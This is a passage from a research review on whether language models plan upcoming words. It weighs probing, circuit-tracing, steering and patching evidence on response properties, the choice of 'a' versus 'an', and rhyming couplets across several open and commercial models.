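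The timing also suggests that the model gathers information about the next topic when that information is needed. In Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, text decoded from activations shortly before a paragraph break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the next paragraph, compared with 0.48 at the break. When Pochinkov and colleagues inserted a paragraph break five tokens too early, the similarity at that point was 0.45. The information was evidently available before the real break, and a break could trigger the model to gather it, although they found that this did not happen in general.

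The subject of upcoming text is much easier to recover than its exact words. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports a control on ordinary text with three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. The models continued 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, always choosing the most likely token. Linear probes predicted the token *k* places ahead, and a prediction counted as correct if that token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better at any layer than a baseline that used only token frequency.

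The probes' training data, 1,000 passages, contained few examples of any rare word, and a stronger decoder might predict words further ahead. But *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also shows a rapid decline with distance, in the mutual information between activations on an artificial grammar. Ordinary prose rarely requires a particular word eight tokens later, whereas a rhyme does, and a chess move may require a particular follow-up. The control therefore rules out a detailed plan of upcoming words that any linear probe could read, but the model may still plan in special cases.

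### From decodable to planned

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, make the strongest claim from probes. They tested eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, four of them base models and four with post-training. Small neural networks read the models' activations and tried to predict six properties of the response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
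- the animal in a story
- the answer to a multiple-choice question, when the model had to explain first
- whether an answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether the model would judge a statement correctly

The probes beat random guessing on all the classification tasks, and their estimates of length and number of steps correlated with the real values. They kept some of their accuracy on other datasets for the same task. They also did better than the models' own forecasts. Base models' estimates of the length of their answers had almost no correlation with the actual lengths. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt.

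Suppose, however, that a model represents no animal until it has to write one. The prompt sets each story at a pond, on a farm, in a forest or in a kitchen, equally often. Each setting has a different typical animal, such as a duck for the pond, which appears in 70% of the stories set there, while the other three animals appear in 10% each. The activations at the end of the prompt represent the setting, because it affects almost everything the model writes next. A probe trained on those activations would learn to predict the typical animal for each setting and be right 70% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A program that searched the prompt for the setting and named its typical animal would be just as accurate.

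A comparison with random guessing can't exclude this. A fairer baseline is a classifier that reads only the visible text, and even a crude one can do well. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's first attempt at a program would work. The study therefore removed the linear effect of length from the activations before probing them.

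The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on activations from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning scored 0.76 at predicting whether the final answer would be correct, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A baseline that used the probabilities of those tokens scored only 0.52, but one that used the text of the prompt and the same 48 tokens scored 0.64, which halved the probe's lead. The paper acknowledges that the activations do not outperform every possible predictor that uses the text.

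The same explanation could apply to several of the properties that Dong and colleagues chose. A request for a detailed overview will get a long answer, and a harder maths problem will usually take more steps. It is odd to call the correctness of an answer a plan, since a probe that predicts mistakes has more likely detected a difficult question than an intention to answer it wrongly.

Dong and colleagues generated responses by always choosing the most likely token. The prompt therefore fixed every property of the response, whether or not the model had represented that property, as it does for any text generated at a temperature near zero. For random sampling, they suggest training probes to predict how often each outcome occurs, but leave this for later work.

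A flexible probe can also infer part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. The probes' performance levelled off at 128 hidden units or fewer, which counts against pure memorisation, but a probe needs very few units to infer "duck" from "pond". Some examples also came from partly written responses, cut off several tokens before the revealing word, so the text may already have contained hints.

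Dong and colleagues followed two of the properties through a response and found that the probes' accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and recovered towards the end. They interpret this as an initial plan, followed by more local writing and then a phase in which the accumulated text makes the outcome clearer. But a plan that guides the writing ought to remain available in the middle. The model might store it there in a form the probes were not trained to detect, or at earlier positions it can attend to. The late recovery can be explained without a plan, since the text reveals more of the outcome as it grows.

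Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models use the information the animal probe finds. They took opening sentences from 1,000 simple children's stories and asked models to add a sentence with a new animal. They kept only the four most common animals and trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which the original study also tested, the probe's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first, close to the original result. The scores for the Qwen3 models varied, and only two were near 0.6.

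They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. If one prompt led to a fox and the other to an owl, they replaced the activations at the last token of the fox prompt with those from the owl prompt, in every layer at once. A model that followed a plan stored at that token should now write about an owl. In every model they tested, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the second animal, and more than 70% kept the original one. Some of the switches may be accidental, because a disturbance that replaced the fox with one of the other three animals at random would produce an owl a third of the time.

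The stories also showed little sign that the models had chosen earlier words to fit the animals. In one, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but those adjectives would suit many other animals. Hanna and Ameisen therefore doubt that the models met their condition for backward planning.

This does not contradict the measurements of Dong and colleagues, who define response planning as successful prediction from the activations and call the causal question a primary challenge for future research. But it makes "planning" a misleading name for what they measured, at least for the animals. Nobody has shown that the other five properties would fail the same test, but Ma and Rui found a similar split for rhymes. Probes succeeded on several models, but only one model relied on the information at the position the probes read.

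The patching test is also limited because it changed activations only at the last token, so the model could still attend to the rest of the prompt. The activations over the story's opening sentence can't contain a plan for the new animal, because the request for one comes afterwards. But the request is a dozen or so tokens long, and a plan could be spread over all of them. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that if several features carry the plan, an experimenter would have to change all of them to see a strong effect, and they note that the intervention worked better on Llama 3 than on the other models. A more decisive test would replace the activations over the whole request and leave those over the opening sentence unchanged.

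## Choosing "a" or "an" for a noun not yet written

The article before "accountant" has to be "an" to match the noun, and a mistake is easy to see, unlike with the adjectives in the children's stories. Hanna and Ameisen used this dependence to test whether changing a model's representation of a noun changes the article the model writes before it, and found that it does in the larger models they studied.

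### Three agreement tasks

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, plus a 32-billion-parameter model in the tests that needed only the model's output. Each prompt leads towards a particular word, and a short word before it, such as "a" or "an", has to agree with that word.

| Task | Prompt | Expected continuation | Recall of the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | "an": above 0.8 only from 14 billion parameters |
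| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | "is": perfect from 8 billion |
| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es (The sea animal with eight tentacles is) | el pulpo (the octopus) | "la": never above 0.6 |

Recall of "a" or "an" is the share of prompts requiring that word on which it was the model's most likely token. Overall accuracy would be misleading because 353 of the 458 prompts require "a", so a model that always chose "a" would be right 77% of the time. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters did always choose "a". Recall of "an" then rose smoothly through the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

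The small models could often produce the expected noun when given the correct article; models generally did so more than 60% of the time. The is/are task more clearly separates producing the later word from choosing an earlier word that agrees with it. Every model produced the correct number when given the correct verb. But when the small models had to choose the verb themselves, they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", so the result of the subtraction did not affect their choice of verb.

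Post-training does not explain the models' success at choosing articles. Among models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the base models had slightly higher recall of "an" than the post-trained ones. The post-trained models did much better on "is", perhaps because post-training includes a lot of arithmetic.

### From "financial records" to "an"

To see how a model chooses between "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen replaced its feed-forward blocks with transcoders, corrected for the transcoders' errors on each prompt, and calculated how strongly each feature raised the activation of later ones. The result is a causal diagram called a feature circuit. It treats the attention weights as fixed, so it misses any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends.

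In the 14-billion model, the circuit for the accountant prompt runs as follows:

1. The words "financial records" activate features for accounting and accountants at the last token, "is".
2. These activate features that raise the score of "accountant" or of its first letters, "acc".
3. Those in turn activate features that promote "an".
4. The "an" features raise the score of "an" in the output.

The "accountant" features seem to represent the word wherever it comes up, and are not specific to planning. Much of the remaining computation probably establishes that an article should come next and promotes "a" and "an" together, which would explain why only a modest share of the total influence on the output passes through the noun's features.

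Some models that do badly on the task also have noun features. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had many noun features active on the "an" prompts they got right and far fewer on those they got wrong. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases, and the two smallest models had hardly any. So at least part of the improvement with size is in how reliably a model represents the noun before it has to choose the article.

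### Removing and boosting the noun

A circuit diagram is a hypothesis about causes, so the experimenters tested it by changing the features and checking whether the article changed. A program selected features that were active at "is" and linked to the planned noun. A feature counted as linked if it raised the noun's score or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. The experimenters set these features to zero on prompts the model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five on prompts it had answered incorrectly.

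Zeroing the features lowered the probability of the correct article, and multiplying them raised it sharply, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. As a control, the experimenters did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing those occasionally lowered the probability too, but multiplying them never produced the improvement.

Almost all of these effects occurred on prompts that require "an", probably because "a" is the default. "A" is much more common, so a model with no information about the noun will predict it. Deleting "biologist" from the computation therefore leaves "a" as the most likely article, and boosting "biologist" is not necessary to produce "a". The model needs information about the noun only to predict "an", so a correct "a" is almost no evidence of planning.

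The same bias appears in GPT-2 Large, a much older model. According to the LessWrong post *we found an neuron in gpt 2* (2023), the model made "an" its top prediction 1,500 times in a sample of about 10 million tokens that contained "an" 12,000 times. On a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree, the first 30 layers moved the scores towards "a", and the next layer reversed this, largely through a single neuron that promotes "an". But the prompt had already mentioned the apple, so the experiment could not show that the model represented a noun absent from the text.

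The measurements on Qwen3 concern the backward half of planning, in which the planned noun affects the article before it. A separate test shows that the same kind of feature can also produce the noun, even in an unrelated text. Hanna and Ameisen boosted the noun features while models continued children's stories, and the models often wrote the noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. The features' effect on the article seems to depend on whether an article is already likely in that context.

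Spanish gave much weaker results. Changing the planned noun had little effect on whether the models chose "el" or "la", mainly because few features for the noun were active at that point. The active features often responded to the English word, such as "octopus", which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen3's Spanish is not good enough. The failure is also evidence against a general planning ability that a model could apply to any kind of agreement. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with cases that are common in training and where planning reduces the loss most.

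### Two simpler explanations

The accountant feature might promote "an" directly, without the model computing the article from the noun. A feature adds a vector to the activation, and the model scores each token by comparing the final activation with that token's vector. If the vector for "accountant" happened to resemble the one for "an", the feature would raise both scores. Together with a mechanism that promotes articles in general, this would produce the right article.

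Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while freezing all the others, so that only the direct effect could reach the output. Zeroing the noun features then did less damage, and multiplying them by five hurt as often as it helped. Most of the noun features' benefit evidently passes through other features, as the circuit suggests.

The answer is less clear in Chinese, where a measure word goes between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The noun determines which measure word is correct. On ten sentences, the experimenters suppressed the features for one noun and boosted those for another. The measure word changed to the expected one in 20% of cases for the weakest model and 52% for the best. With the other features frozen, the effect was still about half as large. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, which may be why direct promotion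 by the noun's features works better there.

The other explanation is that a model stores "an accountant" as a single unit that takes several tokens to write. Choosing "an" would then be the start of writing that unit and would require no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply with the is/are task, where features for the number 1 influence the choice of "is" in "there is 1 dog left". A model is much less likely to store "is 1 dog" as a unit, and the number depends on a subtraction in the prompt. They also found that when they forced the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30% to 40% of the time, as in "a accountant", so the noun does not depend on its usual article. The single-unit explanation may still hold for very common phrases.

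### Steering the answer to a question

These circuits come from one family of models. Maar and colleagues used a cruder method on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They chose pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that suggest one or the other. Two worked examples in the prompt, ending in "a bicycle" and "an airplane", showed the models how to answer.

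For each pair of nouns, they averaged the activations over 13 questions about each noun, took the difference between the two averages, multiplied it by 1.5, and steered with the result at a single token in a single layer. They picked the layer and token that worked best for each model. The token was usually the last word of the question, but in some Llama and Qwen models it was the question mark. In both cases, they steered before the model had written any of its answer.

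Steering shifted the choice between "a" and "an" in the expected direction in all 23 models. Steering from "elephant" towards "whale" made "an" less common and "a" more common, and steering the other way had the opposite effect. The target noun also became more frequent, though it remained far below its normal rate on questions that strongly suggested the other noun. Maar and colleagues infer that the information is spread over several layers and positions, so changing one of them changes only part of the information.

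The main strength of this result is that it holds across many models, even those with 1 billion parameters. It is less specific than the experiments on Qwen3, because the average difference between questions about elephants and questions about whales includes everything that distinguishes them, such as trunks and oceans, as well as any planned answer. Steering may therefore make the model process a different question and then choose the article in its usual way, whatever that is. The same problem arose with the counting model.

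A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters tests the planned word more directly. One question was: "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer began "Now there", so the model had to choose a verb before giving the number. Steering the model from 3 towards 1 at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of its answers to this question and "1" in 58%. When the experimenters instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so the change of verb alone does not explain the change of number.

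On average, however, the same steering produced "1" in only 9% of answers, and steering from 1 towards 3 never produced "3". Each answer had only ten test questions. If the question about keys was among them, it accounts for nearly all the switches to "is".

### The sound of the next word

In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) looked for a representation of the next word's first sound, which determines the article. They trained a classifier to separate the vectors of words like "apple" from those of words like "banana". The classifier was also right about almost all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university", where the first letter is misleading, so it had found a direction for sound and not just spelling.

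They then trained a linear map to predict the word after the article from the activation just before the article. In late layers, the correct word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. Using the same map in reverse, they located the sound direction in the earlier activation and set the activation's value along that direction to the average for the other article. At the best layer, this flipped the article in 84% to 90% of cases in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and in 86% of cases in a Llama model with 70 billion. Similar experiments on French and Italian articles that depend on sound worked somewhat less often.

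These small models seem to do what the smallest Qwen3 models could not. But Kim and Lee kept only examples on which a model had already predicted both the article and the next word correctly, so they studied how models succeed without measuring how often they do.

Their intervention also does not rule out the direct explanation. It works only in late layers, where the activation already favours one article, and a direction that separates "an" cases from "a" cases in those layers may partly encode the article itself. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they have not identified the computation behind the effect. Their result fits well with the Qwen3 circuit, but the circuit is better evidence that the model chooses the noun before the article.

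### A horizon of two tokens

The plan extends only to the noun, two tokens ahead, and the article does not always depend on the noun. The article has to match the sound of the next word, so a bookkeeper can be "an experienced bookkeeper". A model could therefore choose every article correctly without representing anything beyond the word that follows it.

Ordinary pretraining puts limited pressure on a model to plan even this much. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it is penalized for that one error, and the training text then supplies the correct "an" before the model has to predict the noun. When a model generates its own text, it has to continue from its mistake. Hanna and Ameisen therefore suggest that training on a model's own output, as in reinforcement learning, may create more pressure to plan, but their experiments did not test this.

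## Whether models choose a rhyme before they write the line

A couplet is a harder test of planning than an article. A noun usually follows its article immediately, but the word that rhymes with "grab it" may come six or seven words after the line break, and the words in between don't have to agree with it grammatically. Claude 3.5 Haiku passes this test on at least some couplets. The open models that researchers have tested keep track of the sound the second line has to end on, but there is much less evidence that they choose the word itself early and write towards it.

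### The carrot and the rabbit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the original experiment on the carrot couplet, run with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Taking the most likely token at each step, the model followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise. It would write about hunger without choosing an ending in advance, and features for the sound and features for the topic would combine to favour "rabbit" only at the last word.

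To check, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features and traced which of them had raised the score of "rabbit". Much of the influence came from the line break, before the model had written any of the second line:

1. Features active at "it" activate features for words that rhyme with it.
2. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break.
3. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features activate others that raise the score of "rabbit".

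The "rabbit" features also affect the middle of the line. When the researchers traced the word "like", they found that "rabbit" promotes features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". A line about a man's hunger needs a comparison if it is to end in "rabbit". Hunger can be called a habit without one, and when the "rabbit" features were suppressed, Haiku wrote a line that ends in "a powerful habit" and has no comparison. The "rabbit" representation thus influences both the ending and the words that lead to it, which meets both of the conditions for planning that Hanna and Ameisen modelled on this experiment.

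In another test, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a feature for "green" from a different poem, intervening at one prompt token at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere could hardly have worked. Injecting "green" elsewhere also had no effect, which is more informative. The published results for this test cover a single poem.

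In the broadest test, on a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Without injection, Haiku ended the line after "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither line rhymes with the first, but both lead sensibly to their last word. One line presented as a success for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as much as the word.

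As a measure of control, the 70% shows that Haiku can write towards a word represented at the line break, but not how often it does so unprompted. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. That fraction is not an estimate of how often Haiku plans its rhymes. In the other half, either the model had not planned a word or it had planned one for which the transcoder had no feature. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they publish are successes.

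### A sound or a word

At the line break, a model could have ready the sound the next line must end on, such as "-ight", a particular word, such as "night", or both. If the first line ends in "light", the sound is already in the prompt, and the model only has to retain it and detect that a rhyme is due. But the model has to choose "night", because that word is not in the prompt.

A model that carries forward only the rhyme sound can write most of the second line freely and find a fitting word near the end. Suppose that at the line break it is certain of the sound "-ight", but will end the line with "night" with probability 0.4, "bright" with 0.3, "sight" with 0.2 and "white" with 0.1. The entropy of the last word is then 1.85 bits, even though the entropy of the rhyme sound is zero. The entropy of the next token is a third quantity, which depends on how uncertain the model is about the line's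 opening word, such as "And" or "The".

Most rhyming experiments replace one rhyme sound with another and count any word with the new sound as a success, so they test whether the model represents the sound. To test whether it has chosen a particular word, an experiment has to keep the sound fixed and change the word. Lindsey and colleagues did this by suppressing "rabbit", and the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

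Maar and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two open models, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion. They steered each model toward "light" or "night" at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight" and sampled 500 second lines each time. Steering changed the probability of a given word by at most 20% in the smaller model and 50% in the larger one, less than when they steered between sounds. They suspect that planning for specific words emerges as models grow. The comparison is rough because they kept only prompts that strongly suggested one of the two words, which left a handful for each word. With so few prompts, the steering vector may have been poor, which would also weaken the effect.

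### Changing the rhyme in 23 models

In their main experiment, Maar and colleagues steered from one rhyme sound to another. They chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "king", and had another model write 105 first lines for each. To steer from "-ick" to "-ain", for example, they used the same method as for "a" and "an", with 85 first lines for each sound. They tried steering at both the last word of the first line and the line break after it. They then sampled 50 second lines for each of the 20 first lines they had held back.

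Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models. Most of them produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produce the correct one, and only the models worst at rhyming did so much less often. For example, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 followed a first line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Both lines have seven words, and they differ from the third word on.

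However, the model gets the rhyme sound from the last word of the first line. Steering at that word worked best in the lower layers, where the activation still largely represents the word itself. Adding the difference between "-ain" and "-ick" words may therefore be much like editing the prompt so that the first line ends in a different word. Any model that rhymes would then change its rhyme, even one that chooses the rhyming word only at the end of the second line, so the evidence for planning has to come from the rest of that line.

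The researchers devised a regeneration test for this. They took a second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed its last word and the entire first line. The model then had to supply the last word again with no rhyme to match. If it still chose an "-ick" word unusually often, the rest of the line must have favoured one. All 23 models chose words from the original rhyme family more often than chance, measured by how often words from other rhyme families appeared. Lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured the original one.

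The words before the rhyme make it more likely, but the test doesn't show how early the preparation starts. Few nouns plausibly follow "Bathed in a golden", so the model could have chosen "light" only when it wrote "golden". Some of the effect may also come from the topic, since "light", "night" and "bright" tend to occur in the same poems, and a line about the evening sky would favour "-ight" words even if sound had no influence on the wording.

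In Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, the preparation seems to start late. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads (units that each have their own pattern of attention) that attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second. The information they retrieve makes a significant difference only at certain tokens, usually towards the end of the second line. Copying the output of only these two heads from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in four couplets.

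### Fetching the rhyme near the end

Qwen3 models also look up the rhyme late. Hanna and Ameisen had them complete 985 first lines on 43 topics. The model with 14 billion parameters produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or a rhyme about 80% of the time when counting matching vowels, as in "craze" and "page".

Given the first line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The circuits for such couplets show little planning at the start of the second line. Later in the line, features for the approaching end of a poetic line become active. They direct attention to the end of the first line, which brings features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line. These sound features eventually raise the score of "laid".

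The experimenters tested for forward planning by changing the sound features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and the features for another couplet's rhyme by 7. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of couplets, which is a substantial share given how often these models fail to rhyme even without the intervention.

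To test for backward planning, the researchers took the second line written under steering and the original second line, removed the last word from each, and had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words in the steered line had set up the new rhyme, the model should have done better at completing that line. It did equally well with both, so although steering had changed the words in the middle, the changes did not help the model reach the new rhyme.

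Two aspects of the tests may explain why some Qwen3 models passed the regeneration test despite this result. First, the unfinished line is the only clue to the rhyme in the regeneration test, so even slight preparation can show up. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on, which gave the model the rhyme directly, so the line itself may have added little help. Second, steering failed to change the rhyme in more than half of the couplets, so the model may never have been preparing for the new rhyme in many of the "steered" lines. Together, the two tests suggest that Qwen3 adapts its lines to the rhyme a little, but can usually produce the rhyme without doing so.

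Hanna and Ameisen did find a few features for specific words. In some couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for "night" active before it wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features while models continued children's stories, the models often wrote the word, and the larger ones sometimes built a phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". These features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the effect depended on the strength of the boost. A plan for "in the night" covers three words, so it is much closer to the planning behind "an accountant" than to a plan for a whole line.

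### What the line break contributes

In Haiku, the important position was the line break. It comes after the rhyming word and before the first word of the new line, so if its activation contains information about the rhyme, the model has at least carried that information forward from the rhyming word.

Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line, using activations from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better with the activation at the line break than with the one at the next token. In Gemma 3, this difference grew steadily with size, from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama models, it was indistinguishable from zero.

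They then patched activations between couplets with different rhymes. For example, they took a first line ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and replaced its activations with those from a version ending in "fear". When the patch worked, the model completed the second line with "someone would appear". The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when they replaced one token's activations in all layers at once.

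| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma 3 model used the information that probes could read at the line break. Patching the line break one layer at a time had the largest effect in that model at layer 33, where it reached 63%. Patching the last word worked in the early layers but became much less effective at around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work, which shows that the source of the rhyme had shifted from the last word to the line break.

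Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry out most of this transfer. When Ma and Rui replaced only these heads' output at the line break with what they would have produced for the other rhyming word, the new rhyme appeared 57% of the time. Doing the same with five randomly chosen heads had no effect. All these figures come from five pairs of couplets, and results at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs.

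The open Gemma 2 family does this too. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme effectively at the line break in the Gemma 3 model and in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which Ma and Rui did not test. The Gemma 2 model has a feature for words that rhyme with "night" that is active on the last word of the first line and on the line break after it. The feature is not active on the line break after the second line, where no further rhyme is due. This suggests that the model carries the sound forward to complete the rhyme. A similar feature in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters is not active at the line break.

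Even in Gemma 3, the line break is not the only source of the rhyme. The model still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to either the line break or the last word alone, and failed only when they blocked both. The sound that reaches the line break in these experiments was also already in the prompt, so the patching results would look the same whether the model had already chosen "appear" or had only encoded that the line should rhyme with "fear".

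### Small models and the word about to be written

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) at first reported a planning position like Haiku's in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. Suppressing the features for the expected rhyme and injecting one for "around" raised that word's probability from almost zero to nearly one half, but only when done at the last token of the prompt. According to a later note on the paper, this position differs from Haiku's. The model was about to write the rhyme anyway, so the result is compatible with improvisation.

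A follow-up by the same author, *Planning or Improvisation?*, extended the test to Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Random features also usually had their largest effect at or near the end of the prompt, though that effect was much weaker. The position of the peak therefore partly reflects where an added vector can most directly affect the next token.

The follow-up also repeated the experiment with the prompt ending at the line break, so that the model had to write the whole last line. Steering Gemma 2 towards "around" at the line break made that word come first in 703 of 720 lines, but the effect had worn off by the end of the line and the rhyme stayed the same. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about", the last word of the line before.

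The features may have been the wrong ones, so the last experiment did not use any. It used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Replacing the activations at the line break in every layer with those from the other poem produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without any intervention. Chance could explain this difference, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%.

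This patching result covers only the Gemma model, because Llama rarely rhymed on the poems the design needed. The patch also leaves the last word of the third line in place, so the model can still attend to it. Ma and Rui found the same near-zero effect at the line break in much larger models, but patching the last word did change those models' rhymes. The line break in Gemma 2 evidently doesn't carry the rhyme, but the experiment can't show when the model picks the rhyming word. *Planning or Improvisation?* therefore treats improvisation as the simplest reading but does not call it a finding.

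### One couplet and sixty programs

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to the post-trained version of the same small Gemma 2 model, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They checked every token of the line and found no feature that met their definition of planning, though this result comes from a single couplet. Features that promote "habit" began to matter only at the last word. The circuit for that word contained one group of features for sounds and another for compulsion, which was active on phrases such as "had to grab". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Haiku, with the model combining sound and meaning at the final word.

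The definition would also have missed a plan that specified only the rhyme sound, such as a feature for "-it" that shaped the whole line, unless "habit" were among the tokens that feature promotes most.

The same model met the definition on some short Python programming tasks but not on others. The researchers examined 60 tasks that the model solved and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, reaching no verdict on the other 36. In one planning case, the model has to sort pairs by their second element, which Python calls element 1. When the model writes the comma after the list's name, a feature that promotes the later "1" is already active. Suppressing that feature makes the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the program no longer sorts by the right element.

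This is a plausible plan, because the comma is only needed if a sorting rule follows. Another case is harder to accept, in which the model computes the n-th tetrahedral number (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid) with the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. According to Nainani and colleagues, a feature active as early as the word "find" in the prompt shows the model planning the "2" in this formula. But their description of the task suggests that the prompt asks the model to find the n-th tetrahedral number. If so, "find" comes before the words that identify the problem, and the feature's activation there cannot hold a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature did make the model switch to a different, incorrect method, but that may be because it disturbed how the model read the rest of the prompt.

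The researchers also ran the tasks on the base model, which solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral numbers, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus-sign feature produced the correct formula. The researchers conclude that post-training improves the choice of target and does not create planning from nothing. There were few tasks, and all were chosen because the post-trained model had solved them, so the base model was bound to look worse overall. That selection does not explain why the base model failed only on planning tasks, but those may have been harder.

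### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement is about where to intervene in the text. Interventions at the last word of the first line change the rhyme in almost every open model above about 4 billion parameters, and in many smaller ones. Interventions at the line break change it in Haiku and a few Gemma models. A study that tests only the line break will therefore find no effect in most models. Testing only the last word will show an effect in nearly all of them, including any that don't choose a rhyme until they reach the end of the second line.

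Similar findings lead to different conclusions because the definitions of planning differ. Maar and colleagues count a stored rhyme sound as enough for forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen also accept a sound, but only if the words leading up to the rhyme accommodate it. Nainani and colleagues require a feature for the rhyming word itself.

Size is only part of the explanation. The line break is inactive in Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and active in the version with 27 billion, which looks like an effect of scale. But it is also inactive in Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and active in Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Some difference in the models' design or training must also matter, but nobody has identified it. Anthropic has not published the size of Haiku, so comparing it with open models is partly guesswork.

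How researchers find features also affects what they can detect. Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from the word "rabbit" to what influenced it, which can lead to a feature at any position. *Planning or Improvisation?* searched for features whose output vectors resemble the vectors of rhyming words. Such features tend to make a model write a word immediately, and the steering features were already mostly inactive at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen selected their sound features with an automatic rule that, by their own account, misses many of them. Leaving some of the original features untouched would weaken the steering and could hide a plan. Patching avoids this problem by replacing the whole activation, but it can't distinguish a word from a sound unless the two runs share a rhyme.

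Steering strength is the least standardised part of these experiments. *Planning or Improvisation?* notes that the Haiku study gives no numerical strength for its poem interventions. In its own tests on small models, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25, and the choice of feature mattered even more. In one Qwen3 model, injecting one feature raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold, while injecting another raised it 33,860-fold, though still to less than 1%. The study also found that steering vectors made from average differences are nearly 30 times as long in Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters as in Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. A fixed multiplier, such as the 1.5 that Maar and colleagues used for every model, therefore changes activations by very different amounts in different models. Failure to steer a model at one strength is weak evidence that it has no plan, and success at a high strength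 may show only that the model can be forced to write towards a word.

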